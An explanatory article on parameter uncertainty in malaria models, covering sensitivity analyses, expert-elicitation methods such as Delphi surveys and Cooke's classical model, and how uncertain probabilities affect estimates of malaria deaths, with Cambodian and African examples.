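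The result does not always appear with the disclaimer. On its page for a follow-up project that began in 2023, the Menzies School of Health Research, an Australian institute, states that the unified strategy would lead to substantially fewer cases and deaths "overall in Cambodia". The modellers do support the direction of that effect, but the sentence applies it to a real country without mentioning the assumptions. The same page describes a sensible response to weak parameters, which is to identify the missing data that would most improve policy decisions and collect those first.

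### Changing one parameter at a time

Walker and colleagues ran a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis to find out which parameters mattered most. They set each parameter to 80% and then 120% of its usual value, holding the others fixed, and ran 50 simulations at each setting. They capped probabilities at 1.

The mosquito parameters had the most influence on infections with both species: the biting rate, the mosquitoes' death rate, the chances of transmission in each direction, and how fast the parasite matures in the mosquito. The next most influential were how infectious symptomless carriers are, how long they stay infected, how susceptible partly immune people are, and how readily sick people get treatment. Vivax infections also depended on how often hypnozoites survive an untreated infection. Broadly the same parameters influenced the number of deaths.

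Changing all parameters by the same 20% makes them easy to rank but ignores how uncertain each one is. The table compares the values tested with the ranges in the preprint's supplement for some of the influential parameters.

| Parameter (falciparum) | Value used | Values tested | Range in supplement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biting rate per day | 0.38 | 0.30–0.46 | 0.1–0.5 | Calibrated |
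| Infectious mosquito infects person, per bite | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 0–0.8 | Experts and studies |
| Infectious person infects mosquito, per bite | 0.1 | 0.08–0.12 | 0–0.5 | Experts and studies |
| Infectiousness without symptoms, relative to ill people | 0.1 | 0.08–0.12 | 0.05–0.8 | Assumed |
| Availability of treatment | 0.3 | 0.24–0.36 | 0–1 | Assumed |

The infectiousness of symptomless carriers could be eight times the value the model assumes and still fall within the range, but the test only went up to 1.2 times that value. A parameter that ranks fifth for a 20% change might well rank first if the modellers varied each parameter across its full range.

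Testing parameters singly also misses what happens when several are wrong together. Let b be the biting rate, h the chance that an infectious person infects a mosquito, and m the chance that an infectious mosquito infects a person. Other things being equal, the number of new infections that one infected person causes through mosquitoes is proportional to

b² × h × m.

The biting rate counts twice because a mosquito must bite once to pick up the parasite and again to pass it on. If the true biting rate is 20% above the model's value, transmission is 44% higher than in the model. If the true values of b, h and m are all 20% above the model's, transmission is about twice as high (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), and if all three are 20% below, it is about 59% lower (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Errors in different parameters might also cancel out. A one-at-a-time analysis does not test these combinations, and the authors warn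 that it shows sensitivity to each parameter "in isolation".

The 50 runs of each scenario use the same parameter values and differ only by chance, so their narrow spread does not reflect any error in the biting rate. As a rule of thumb, a random count of about n events varies by around √n, so 10,000 infections would vary by about 1% and 25 infections by about 20%. A thousand runs would measure this chance variation more precisely but still would not account for an error in the biting rate.

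Walker and colleagues say that assessing the uncertainty in the output requires a full probabilistic sensitivity analysis, "particularly if using the model to inform public health policy". In such an analysis, modellers draw all the uncertain parameters at once from probability distributions, run the model, and repeat this many times. The main obstacle is probably choosing the distributions and fitting them to data so that they exclude combinations that contradict survey findings, rather than computing time. A ten-year simulation takes minutes. At three minutes each, 1,000 sets of parameters under six policy combinations would occupy a single processor for about twelve days, and one run per set would be enough because chance adds so little variation.

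### Cambodia's falling case counts

Cambodia reported 1,384 malaria cases in 2023, of which 94% were vivax and 2%, or about 28 cases, were falciparum. Vivax cases were down 63% from 2022 and falciparum cases were down 95%. Total cases then fell by 84% in 2025, according to Quick News Africa's *Cambodia records 84% drop in malaria cases in 2025* (2026). In July 2026 the Cambodian news site CEN (2026) reported, in Khmer, a Health Ministry statement that the country had found no new locally transmitted cases in the first six months of the year and had recorded no malaria deaths since 2018. The statement covers new transmission, so it may not count relapses from older vivax infections.

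In all six modelled combinations, malaria was still present after ten years, whereas Cambodia seems to have come close to elimination in about half that time. The model would have been wrong as a forecast, but Cambodia did not follow any of its scenarios. The model keeps the availability of treatment fixed and does not explicitly include measures other than drugs, such as bed nets, while Cambodia was expanding its network of village workers who test and treat people near the forest. In Kampong Speu, confirmed cases fell from 5,484 in 2019 to 126 in 2023. Less testing does not explain the fall, because the number of tests rose from about 34,000 to 116,000 over the same period.

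The simulated population was also not meant to represent the whole country. Of its 100,000 people, about 1,000 start out ill with falciparum malaria and another 25,000 carry the parasite without symptoms, figures based on a survey in one of the worst-affected provinces. The model counts every infection, while reported cases include only people who were tested.

For the same reasons, the fall in cases does not support the model either. The fall is hard to credit to wider radical cure, which the model's results favour, because falciparum fell faster than vivax in 2023 and radical cure acts mostly on vivax in the model. Testing the model against Cambodia's figures would require running it with the measures the country actually took and comparing the results with the records. Since the disclaimer rules out reading the existing results as a forecast, it would be unfair to judge them directly against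 national case counts, and those counts cannot easily show whether the model is any good.

Single parameters are easier to check than projections because they do not depend on which policy a country chose. The supplement gives a 0.66% chance of dying from falciparum during standard treatment, taken from an earlier Asia-Pacific model. At that rate, the 1,357 falciparum cases recorded in Kampong Speu in 2019 would mean about nine deaths. The ministry reports none in the whole country, so either some deaths went unrecorded or 0.66% is too high for patients whom village workers find and treat early.

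A drug-resistance model of Cambodia has a similar disclaimer for a different reason. In *Novel anti-malarial drug strategies to prevent artemisinin partner drug resistance*, Kunkel, White and Piola (2021) studied mefloquine and piperaquine, two longer-lasting drugs that doctors combine with artemisinin. They did fit their model to trends in cases, prevalence and resistance from 2000 to 2018, separately for eastern and western Cambodia. They then compared three policies from 2020 to 2025: existing treatment, a triple combination containing both partner drugs, and preventive drugs for people at high risk.

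In the baseline runs by Kunkel and colleagues, mefloquine resistance rose under the existing treatment and fell under the triple combination, which had almost no effect on the number of cases. Preventive drugs cut cases for about a year, but cases then rebounded above the level under the existing treatment, and piperaquine resistance was higher than under the other policies. Kunkel and colleagues call these results "predicted", but they write that nobody should treat them as quantitative predictions of malaria incidence in Cambodia. The model held everything except the drug policies constant from 2018, and falciparum cases had dropped rapidly by the time they published. They link the drop to the timing of other measures, including mobile malaria workers and a crackdown on illegal logging that keeps people out of the forests where they catch malaria.

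Their conclusions about resistance held up better. The limited genetic data from after 2018 changed in the same direction as the model's results, though perhaps at different speeds. Fewer parasites carried the marker for piperaquine resistance and more carried the one for mefloquine resistance. Kunkel and colleagues also tried to overturn their finding by changing several assumptions. Resistance to both drugs rose under the triple combination only when, in the same run, they made doubly resistant parasites fitter, made the triple treatment less effective against them, and gave the two resistance markers the same effect on treatment failure.

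## Parameters taken from expert judgement

Walker and colleagues relied on expert judgement for the risk of death from untreated vivax malaria, and Griffin and colleagues did the same for severe falciparum malaria outside hospital. No experiment could measure either risk, because doctors may not withhold treatment to count the deaths.

### What trials and records leave out

People in trials usually get better care than other patients. In the final trial of the RTS,S malaria vaccine, all children who fell ill had access to good treatment and very few died of malaria. According to *Potential public health impact of RTS,S malaria candidate vaccine in sub-Saharan Africa*, this does not represent real conditions in the region.

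Some trials include patients who receive no malaria drug, but they give limited evidence about deaths from untreated malaria. *Strict adherence to malaria rapid test results*, a cost-benefit study, draws on a trial in Burkina Faso in which one treated child died, or 0.25% of treated cases, and no untreated patient did. However, almost all the untreated patients had received antibiotics, mostly cotrimoxazole, which still has some effect on malaria there. The untreated group was also small. If all n patients in a group survive, the upper 95% limit on the death rate is about 3/n, so even 100 patients with no deaths are compatible with a death rate of 3%.

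Hospital records give good figures for deaths among patients who reach a ward. According to *Community access to rectal artesunate for malaria (CARAMAL)*, the best estimate is that 8.5% of African children with severe malaria die when they get optimal treatment. *Incidence and admission rates for severe malaria and their impact on mortality* (Camponovo, Bever and colleagues, 2017) explains that no similar figure exists for those who stay at home, because a household survey is unlikely to take place during the few days of a severe attack and relatives' descriptions of symptoms cannot reliably identify one afterwards.

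The closest ethical substitute for withholding treatment is probably to compare patients who sought treatment early with those who sought it late. Mousa, Al-Taiar and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of delayed treatment of uncomplicated P. falciparum malaria*, pooled individual patients' records from many centres to study how delay affects progression to severe illness. But clinic records omit children who die at home before reaching a clinic.

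### Three ways of asking experts

Modellers fill such gaps by asking specialists. Many have simply asked a colleague for a number, but *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for health economists, recommends a formal protocol to reduce bias and describes three leading ones.

In a **Delphi survey**, an organiser sends the same questionnaire to experts who never meet, collects their answers, and returns a summary without names. The experts see the summary and answer again, and may change their minds. The organiser repeats this until the answers settle or people stop replying, and usually reports the median. Anonymity prevents a senior or talkative member from dominating the group.

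The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings experts together with a facilitator. *Welfare of broilers on farm* describes a panel on chicken welfare that followed very similar steps. The panel first reviewed the available evidence. Each member then privately wrote down a lower and an upper limit for the unknown quantity, followed by a median and quartiles. The facilitator displayed everyone's answers in a table, asked for the reasons behind them, and let members revise. Finally, the group worked towards a single collective judgement.

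**Cooke's method**, also known as the classical model, tests the experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed it in the 1980s. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every unknown quantity and for a set of calibration questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the calibration questions, or will learn them during the study, but the experts do not.

The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 calibration questions, one would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1. Write pⱼ for the expected shares, sⱼ for the observed ones and N for the number of questions. The method calculates

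2N × Σⱼ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The resulting calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For an expert whose counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so that 8 of the 20 true answers lie outside ranges that should contain 90% of them, the score is about 0.006.

A second score measures how informative the expert is, which means how narrow the ranges are. Without it, an expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be of any use. An expert's weight is proportional to

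calibration × informativeness,

or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analysts use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

*Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises Delphi surveys for trying to eliminate uncertainty by forcing agreement, whereas Cooke's method keeps each expert's uncertainty and uses it. The criticism does not fit every Delphi survey, since the malaria survey described below ended without agreement.

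### How accurate experts are

Most evidence on the accuracy of expert judgement comes from Cooke's method, because it includes questions with known answers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts failed a statistical test of calibration that a well-calibrated expert would fail only 5% of the time. Experts can fail because the ranges they give are too narrow, which is overconfidence, or because the ranges are too high or too low.

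The figure of three-quarters may be somewhat too high. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows by simulation that the standard method gives well-calibrated experts scores that are too low when the calibration questions are related, because one unlucky surprise then counts several times.

Experts differ by more than luck would explain. Cooke and his co-authors shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each simulated expert had a mix of answers from the real ones. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

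It is hard to tell in advance which experts will forecast well. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good expert forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Knowledge of the subject does help. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers did significantly better than students on technical questions but not on general knowledge.

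Whether to weight experts by their scores is more contested. The same 2022 paper reports that Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but the researchers had set and tested the weights on the same questions, which favours the method. Cooke and his co-authors used a fairer test by setting the weights on about 80% of the questions in each study and scoring the result on the rest. The weighted combination scored better in 42 of 49 studies because its uncertainty ranges were narrower, although its average calibration score was a little lower than that of equal weights (0.43 against 0.54, where perfect calibration averages 0.5).

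However, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as performance-based weights or only slightly worse. Performance-based weights can also be unstable. In one study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, the analysts recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1.

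There is much less doubt that experts should give ranges rather than single values. In a US study of food poisoning, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' median guesses was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. An expert who is only guessing gives a wide range, which adds little probability at any one value, whereas averaging the medians counts that guess as heavily as everyone else's. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights.

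A larger panel does not solve this. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that across 40 panels with 698 experts, averaging the experts' medians was barely better than picking one expert at random. Agreement within a panel did not predict its performance, so a Delphi survey that ends in consensus is not necessarily more accurate. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should not combine point estimates from several experts. His data include quantities with no upper limit, where a single guess can be wrong by a factor of thousands. The danger is probably smaller for a malaria survey that asks for probabilities and reports medians, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and extreme answers affect a median less than an average.

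### The Delphi survey of malaria specialists

Lubell and colleagues ran their survey in 2008 and 2009. They first examined existing models to find parameters that affected the results but lacked data. They invited 27 specialists, chosen for their expertise and international reputation. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 21 the second, and most had worked mainly in Africa. After the first round, the team simplified the questions by merging medium- and high-transmission areas into one group. They also asked separately about forms of severe malaria, such as coma.

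The two questions that matter most for counting deaths are how likely untreated malaria is to become severe and how likely untreated severe malaria is to kill. The table gives the panel's median answer to each, with the range covering the middle half of answers in brackets. The last column is the product of the two medians.

| Patients | Becomes severe | Then dies | Implied deaths per untreated attack |
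|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5, low transmission | 30% (10–58%) | 73% (50–85%) | 22% |
| Under 5, medium or high transmission | 13% (7–30%) | 60% (45–80%) | 7.8% |
| Adults, low transmission | 18% (5–25%) | 70% (50–80%) | 13% |
| Adults, medium or high transmission | 3% (1–5%) | 45% (30–71%) | 1.4% |

The pattern makes sense, since adults in high-transmission areas have the most immunity and should be at the lowest risk. The panel's answers about this group were also close together, with every answer on progression to severe illness at 20% or lower.

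The panellists agreed little on other questions. Their estimates of the chance that untreated severe malaria kills a child ranged from 5% to 100%. In the second round they could see one another's answers, but the answers did not converge. Lubell and colleagues stopped after two rounds because they expected further rounds to lose participants rather than produce agreement. Some panellists were uncomfortable giving numbers without evidence, and a few left questions blank.

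Publishing the experts' disagreement improved on earlier practice. In 1992, Sudre and co-workers used a Delphi survey to estimate that 5% of children with highly chloroquine-resistant infections would die, but did not report how much the experts' answers differed.

The survey has an important limitation, which is that it asked for point estimates. Each panellist gave one percentage per question and no range. The spread between panellists is therefore known, but not how unsure each of them was. Suppose expert i believes the value is about mᵢ, with a standard deviation of σᵢ. If all experts count equally, the variance of their combined distribution is

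average of σᵢ² + variance of the mᵢ.

The survey measures only how much the experts' answers differ, not how unsure each expert was. Two experts who both answer 60% appear certain, even if each would accept anything from 30% to 90%. For the chance of death from severe malaria in high-transmission areas, the middle half of the answers for young children spans 35 percentage points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 26 points if the answers are roughly bell-shaped. If each expert's own uncertainty had a standard deviation of 20 points, the combined standard deviation would be about 33 points.

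Lubell and colleagues, however, think that some of the variation in the panellists' estimates reflects real differences between the places where they worked. If so, the spread exaggerates the uncertainty about any one place.

A Delphi survey can ask experts for ranges. *Assessment of the Current Surveillance System for Human Leptospirosis in Ecuador* describes one whose organisers wanted each expert's best guess and the uncertainty around it. People without statistical training can express uncertainty if the format is simple. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, experts distributed 20 chips over possible numbers of cases, with each chip representing a 5% probability.

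A number from a Delphi survey can be used in a model without its range. A reader who sees only the 60% in Griffin and colleagues' model cannot know that the answers ran from 5% to 100%. *Development of an agent-based model*, a 2019 study of poor-quality malaria drugs in Uganda, also takes its rate of progression to severe illness from a Delphi study, and adjusts it for the time parents wait before seeking care.

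### The effect on a decision about rapid tests

Lubell and colleagues then entered the answers into a model of a clinic's choice between giving malaria drugs to every child with a fever and using a rapid diagnostic test to treat only those who test positive. The model uses costs and effectiveness data from Uganda and gives the net benefit of testing in dollars. A positive figure means that testing is worth its cost.

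With the panel's median answers, the net benefit was $35 in low-transmission areas and minus $30 in high-transmission areas. Lubell and colleagues then varied one parameter at a time. In high-transmission areas, raising the chance that untreated malaria becomes severe from the median to the panel's highest answer, 80%, changed the net benefit to $12. Lowering it to the lowest answer, 1%, changed the net benefit to minus $242. A health ministry could have received opposite advice depending on which specialist the modellers had asked.

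But the reversal depends on an extreme answer. Only one panellist chose 80%, and all but four said 30% or less. If the net benefit rises evenly between the median and the highest answer, it turns positive only when the chance of severe illness passes about 60%, twice the upper quartile of the panel's answers. Varying this parameter alone therefore probably leaves the net benefit negative for most of the panel's answers. However, several parameters could be wrong together, and Lubell and colleagues point out that combining their effects would have widened the range further.

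The dollar amounts are also hard to interpret. A drop of 14 percentage points from the median of 15% cost $212, while a rise of 65 points gained only $42, even though the expected result in a simple decision tree changes in proportion to any single probability. One might also expect a test that misses some infections to look worse when untreated malaria is more dangerous, but here it looked better. Lubell and colleagues do not explain either result.

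### An implied death rate of 8%

Multiplying the medians for young children in medium- and high-transmission areas (0.13 × 0.60) gives a fatality rate of about 8% for untreated attacks. Lubell and colleagues give 9%, which results from using 0.15 instead of 0.13. But their paper cites much lower rates for malaria attacks in general, 0.3% calculated from WHO data and 1% from a 1991 article by Greenwood and co-workers on severe malaria in African children.

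These two figures include treated patients, which must account for some of the gap. Let c be the share of attacks that receive effective treatment, u the death rate without it and t the death rate with it. The overall death rate is

(1 − c) × u + c × t.

In *Severe malaria*, White (2022), who was one of the Delphi panellists, puts t between 0.01% and 0.1% for uncomplicated falciparum malaria. With u at 7.8% and t at 0.1%, treatment would have to reach 88% of attacks to bring the overall death rate down to 1%, and 97% to bring it down to 0.3%. Camponovo and colleagues list far lower effective coverage, at 26% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 32% in Nigeria and 66% in Uganda, and *Severe outcomes of malaria in children under time-varying exposure* assumes between 20% and 60%. Even at Uganda's level, the formula gives an overall death rate of 2.7%.

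Age explains a little more. The 8% applies to children under five, while WHO's figures cover everyone, and the panel thought adults in the same areas were far less likely to die. If half of all attacks occurred in young children and the rest carried the adult risk, the overall rate would be about 3% at a coverage of 36%, the median that Griffin and colleagues used for Africa. That is still ten times the WHO-based figure. Age is unlikely to explain the gap with Greenwood's 1%, since his article was about children.

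Much of what remains may depend on what counts as a "case". In places with a lot of malaria, many healthy children carry the parasite, so a feverish child with a positive test may be ill with something else. Counting that child as a malaria case makes malaria look less deadly. The definition makes a large difference in the Burkina Faso study, which assumed that, among children under five, untreated malaria kills about 10% of those with many parasites in their blood, about 2.5% of those with any number of parasites, and 0.1% of those with malaria whose rapid test is negative. The 10% is itself an expert opinion, so it does not confirm the Delphi panel's answer. But it suggests that specialists who say 8% or 10% are picturing a child who is ill because of malaria, not every child a clinic would record as a case.

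White describes how the definition of "severe" malaria also changed at successive WHO meetings. In 1995 the experts added prostration, which means being too weak to sit up or drink. This brought in many children with no other sign of danger and lowered the death rate among those who met the definition. Severe anaemia also counts as severe malaria, but fewer than 1% of children in hospital with it may die of it, compared with 8–50% of patients with the most dangerous complications, such as coma or kidney failure.

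The answers to the two Delphi questions can be multiplied only if "severe" means the same thing in both. A panellist might count every child who meets any of the criteria when answering the first question, then think of children in a coma when answering the second, which would make the estimate of deaths too high. Other sources suggest that the 13% figure, if it is right at all, reflects a broad definition. Lubell and colleagues write that probably only 1–2% of children with uncomplicated malaria in endemic areas progress to severe disease, and *Knobs, Adhesion, and Severe Falciparum Malaria* gives about 1% of falciparum cases. These figures include treated patients, so the share without treatment should be higher. The later estimate of deaths from drug resistance used 2% for patients whose treatment had failed.

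The 60% may be too high for a broad definition of severe malaria. In simulations by Camponovo and colleagues, 14–18% of people with severe malaria outside hospital died. This range is not a measurement either, because it depends on assumptions about how many severe cases reach hospital and on the estimate that staying at home roughly doubles the odds of dying. "Outside hospital" can also include people who got some medicine. If 13% of untreated attacks become severe and 15% of those patients die, the overall death rate is about 2%. If 2% become severe and 60% of those patients die, it is 1.2%. Both rates are much closer to Greenwood's figure than the rate produced by the panel's two medians.

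Misdiagnosis may also have influenced the panel. White reports that about a third of African children diagnosed with severe malaria had another main illness, probably sepsis in most cases, and that these children died more often than the rest. Doctors who remember those deaths as malaria deaths would overestimate how often severe malaria kills. The panellists had also built their careers treating very sick patients, and may have had less experience of the many children who recover at home.

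The lower figures also have faults. The simulations by Camponovo and colleagues produced more than twice as many deaths as WHO estimated for the same 41 countries. They attribute the difference partly to data from the late twentieth century, when other infections were more common. If WHO's count were too low by that factor, its 0.3% would become about 0.7%. By contrast, White argues that existing estimates may attribute too many children's deaths to malaria because of misdiagnosis.

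The 8% figure is probably too high for all the cases counted as malaria in health statistics, though it might be reasonable for young children with a heavy infection and no drugs. Multiplying it by official case numbers gives far too many deaths. In 2020 WHO estimated that there had been 229 million cases and 409,000 deaths in 2019. If only a tenth of those cases had gone untreated, and 7.8% of the untreated cases had been fatal, they alone would have caused about 1.8 million deaths.

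### Malaria elicitations since 2020

Recent expert elicitations on malaria have mostly asked about matters other than parameters for transmission models. In *Malaria vector control tools in emergency settings*, for example, 37 of 80 invited experts gave opinions on ways of controlling mosquitoes in crises, and 31 stayed to the end. In *Building a tool to assess malaria surveillance and response capacity*, 30 of 40 experts worked towards agreement on indicators for countries that have eliminated the disease.

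Researchers assessing genetically modified mosquitoes did ask experts for parameters. For *Predicting the spread and persistence of genetically modified dominant sterile male mosquitoes*, four independent experts estimated how long male mosquitoes live and how far they fly. A related study, *Quantifying the risk of vector-borne disease transmission attributable to genetically modified vectors* (Hosack, Ickowicz and Hayes, 2021), allows a rare comparison between malaria experts' estimates and field data. The researchers invited 16 experts and interviewed six of them in 2017. They explained anchoring and overconfidence to the experts and gave them practice questions with known answers. The experts then described probability distributions for the parameters within their expertise, looked at graphs of them, and adjusted them until they seemed right.

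The experts' combined median for one of the parameters, the death rate of wild female mosquitoes, was about 0.10 per day. Hosack and colleagues then added data they had not shown the experts, from an experiment in a village in Burkina Faso where researchers released marked mosquitoes and counted how many they recaptured. This raised the median to about 0.36 per day. At that rate, fewer than 3% of mosquitoes survive the 10 days the parasite needs to develop, compared with 37% at the experts' rate. The survivors also die sooner and bite fewer times, so transmission in the model would be almost 50 times lower, other things being equal.

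This does not prove that the experts were so far off, because they had estimated a yearly average for a large part of West Africa, while the experiment covered one village at one time. Hosack and colleagues therefore regard the original estimates as still relevant. Recapture studies can also mistake mosquitoes that have flown away for dead ones.

Because the experts had given distributions rather than single numbers, Hosack and colleagues could combine their judgement with the data by standard rules of probability, and could give more weight to the two experts who had thought death rates above 0.3 more likely. For untreated malaria, the chance that an attack becomes severe is a better candidate for a similar update than the chance of then dying without hospital care. Mousa and colleagues' records on delayed treatment are relevant to the chance of severe disease, and there is no comparable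 source of data on deaths without hospital care.

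## How parameter uncertainty becomes uncertainty about deaths

The expert estimates of mosquito death rates in Hosack and colleagues' study differed less than fourfold from the estimate in the Burkina Faso field experiment, yet the difference changed modelled transmission almost fiftyfold. An uncertain parameter can affect projected deaths much more, or much less, than its own margin of error suggests. The effect depends on where the parameter enters the calculation and whether calibration corrects the error before the model calculates deaths.

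### Mosquito survival

Malaria researchers summarise the mosquitoes' part in transmission as vectorial capacity. This is the number of infectious bites that eventually result when mosquitoes feed on one infectious person for one day, assuming that all of them pick up the parasite. The usual formula is

C = m × a² × pⁿ / (−ln p).

Here m is the number of mosquitoes per person, a is the number of times a day each one bites a human, p is its chance of surviving a day, and n is the number of days the parasite needs to develop inside it. pⁿ is the share of mosquitoes that live long enough to become infectious. The daily death rate is −ln p, so the survivors have an average of 1/(−ln p) days left. Multiplying pⁿ by 1/(−ln p) gives the average number of infectious days per infected mosquito, shown here for n = 10.

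| Daily survival | Survive 10 days | Days left after that | Infectious days per mosquito |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 19.5 | 11.7 |

Raising p, the probability that a mosquito survives a day, from 0.85 to 0.90 cuts the share of mosquitoes that die each day by a third and multiplies transmission capacity by about 2.7. The result of a sensitivity test can therefore depend heavily on whether modellers vary the survival probability or the death rate. Starting from 0.85, a 10% increase in daily survival raises capacity more than sixfold, while a 10% cut in the daily death rate raises it by about 31%.

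Deaths do not rise in proportion to vectorial capacity, because where transmission is intense, many extra bites land on people who already carry the parasite or have some immunity. Calibration can remove much of the remaining error. Griffin and colleagues, for example, adjusted the mosquito population in each province until simulated infections matched surveys. If they had entered a daily mosquito survival of 0.90 when the true value was 0.85, calibration would have compensated by setting the mosquito population at about 37% of its true size, and the model would still have reproduced the surveys.

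The mistake would then matter mainly when the modellers simulated something that kills mosquitoes. Suppose new nets add 0.05 to the daily death rate. Capacity per mosquito falls by 54% if survival was 0.85 beforehand, and by 59% if it was 0.90. The 2.7-fold uncertainty shrinks to a difference of five percentage points in the predicted reduction. A model that took mosquito numbers from one study and survival from another, with no calibration, would keep the full 2.7-fold uncertainty.

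### Multiplying uncertain probabilities

In the later steps, from illness to death, a model mostly multiplies probabilities. In the Delphi survey by Lubell and colleagues, the median answers were that 13% of untreated malaria attacks in children under five in areas of medium or high transmission become severe, and that 60% of those severe cases end in death. A million such attacks would therefore lead to 130,000 severe cases and 78,000 deaths. This death count is probably too high for malaria attacks in general, but errors in the probabilities affect the result in the same way whatever the starting values.

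Deaths are proportional to both the chance that an attack becomes severe and the chance that a severe case is fatal, so relative errors in the two multiply. If the panel's upper quartiles were right, 30% of attacks would become severe, 2.3 times the median, and 80% of those children would die, 1.33 times the median. Together they would multiply deaths by 3.1, to 240,000. The lower quartiles, 7% and 45%, give 31,500. The chance of becoming severe adds more uncertainty to deaths because its uncertainty is much larger in proportion to its value, even though the panel's answers about fatality covered more percentage points.

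The range from 31,500 to 240,000 deaths is wider than the middle half of the possibilities. Each probability has a one-in-four chance of lying below its lower quartile, but if the two are independent, the chance that both do is only 1 in 16. Deaths can also fall below 31,500 in other ways, for instance if 3% of attacks become severe and 70% of those children die, but a low value for one probability is often combined with an ordinary or high value for the other. If the uncertainty in each probability is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, deaths fall below 31,500 about 18% of the time, and the quartiles of the product are about 40,000 and 185,000.

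The discrepancy grows with the number of steps. Multiplying the lower quartiles of five independent and equally uncertain steps gives roughly the 7th percentile of the result, and with ten steps it gives a value below the 2nd percentile. A modeller who sets every input to a moderately pessimistic value therefore gets a very pessimistic result, even though no single input looks extreme.

### The estimate of 116,000 deaths

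Lubell and colleagues used a chain of this kind to estimate 116,000 additional deaths a year if the failure rate of artemisinin-based treatments rose from 5% to 30% and hospitals went back to quinine. They calculated 22 million extra treatment failures a year, which implies about 88 million treated cases. They attributed 77% of the 116,000 extra deaths, or about 89,000, to these failures and the remaining 27,000 to quinine. The deaths from treatment failure are approximately

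88 million × 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.20 ≈ 88,000.

The 0.25 is the difference between the failure rates, and 0.02 is the chance that a failed treatment leads to severe malaria. The 0.20 is the average chance that a severe case ends in death, across patients who reach a hospital and those who do not, inferred from the results of Lubell and colleagues. The reconstruction is rough, because the 230,000 extra severe cases they reported who survive and the 116,000 deaths add up to 346,000, fewer than the 440,000 severe cases implied by 2% of 22 million.

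The 2% comes from *Effect of High-Dose or Split-Dose Artesunate on Parasite Clearance* (Das, Tripura and colleagues, 2012), a trial that tested whether larger doses, or the same dose split in two each day, would clear resistant parasites faster. It enrolled 79 patients in Pailin, in western Cambodia, and 80 in Wang Pha, in north-western Thailand. Three of the 159 developed severe malaria soon after admission, and one of them, a 30-year-old woman in Pailin, died. Lubell and colleagues describe the evidence as Cambodian, but two of the three severe cases were at the Thai site.

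Three severe cases in 159 patients is 1.9%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 5.4%. Lubell and colleagues tested almost the same range, 0.5% to 5%, and projected extra deaths in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 25,000 to over 300,000 across it. Different outcomes in a few patients would have changed the headline estimate substantially, since one severe case instead of three would have given a rate of 0.6%, and six would have given 3.8%.

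The confidence interval accounts only for chance in who became severely ill. The percentage comes from all 159 treated patients, but the model applies it to patients whose treatment failed. In nine patients the original parasites came back weeks after treatment, and none of them became severely ill. With so few patients, that result is compatible with a true risk of up to about 28%.

The trial patients also differed from the people the model mostly covers. They took every dose under supervision during a week in hospital, and none was younger than six, while most malaria deaths in Africa are in children under five. Lubell and colleagues say 2% also fits WHO's figures for cases and deaths, which gives it some further support, but they still name it as the most important of their poorly supported values.

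Lubell and colleagues cite the Delphi survey and a WHO report for the death rate from severe malaria without hospital care. They use 50% in high-transmission areas and 70% in low-transmission areas, though their table of parameters has 75% for the latter. The 50% lies between the panel's medians for high transmission, which were 60% for young children and 45% for adults.

The opinion-based death rate outside hospital matters less than the 2%. If 60% of severe patients reach hospital and 10.9% of them die there, as in the resistance scenario, changing the death rate outside hospital from 50% to 60% raises the share of severe cases that end in death from 26.5% to 30.5%, a relative increase of about 15%.

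Lubell and colleagues write, "This is not a prediction of how artemisinin resistance is likely to spread," and call their figures "ballpark" estimates of the size of the threat. They add that deciding how much to spend on containing resistance would require the probability that such a scenario will unfold. They assume a 30% failure rate, which they consider conservative because failure rates were higher for earlier drugs and for one artemisinin combination on the Thai border. They also assume that everyone with a recorded case gets an artemisinin-based treatment. By the calculation above, every additional 10 million treated cases adds about 10,000 deaths from treatment failure.

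### Varying one parameter or all of them

Lubell and colleagues analysed the sensitivity of their model in two main ways, so their paper is useful for comparing the methods. In the one-at-a-time analysis, they moved each parameter across a plausible range and drew the results as a tornado diagram, a bar chart with the widest bars at the top. The chance that malaria becomes severe after treatment fails had the largest effect. The number of malaria cases and the death rate among patients given quinine also had large effects.

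A tornado diagram is easy to read and shows which missing data would be most worth collecting, but its bars are only as informative as the ranges used to draw them. Lubell and colleagues used a separate range for each parameter, which is better than the uniform 20% in the Cambodian model, but the bars still do not show how likely the values at their ends are.

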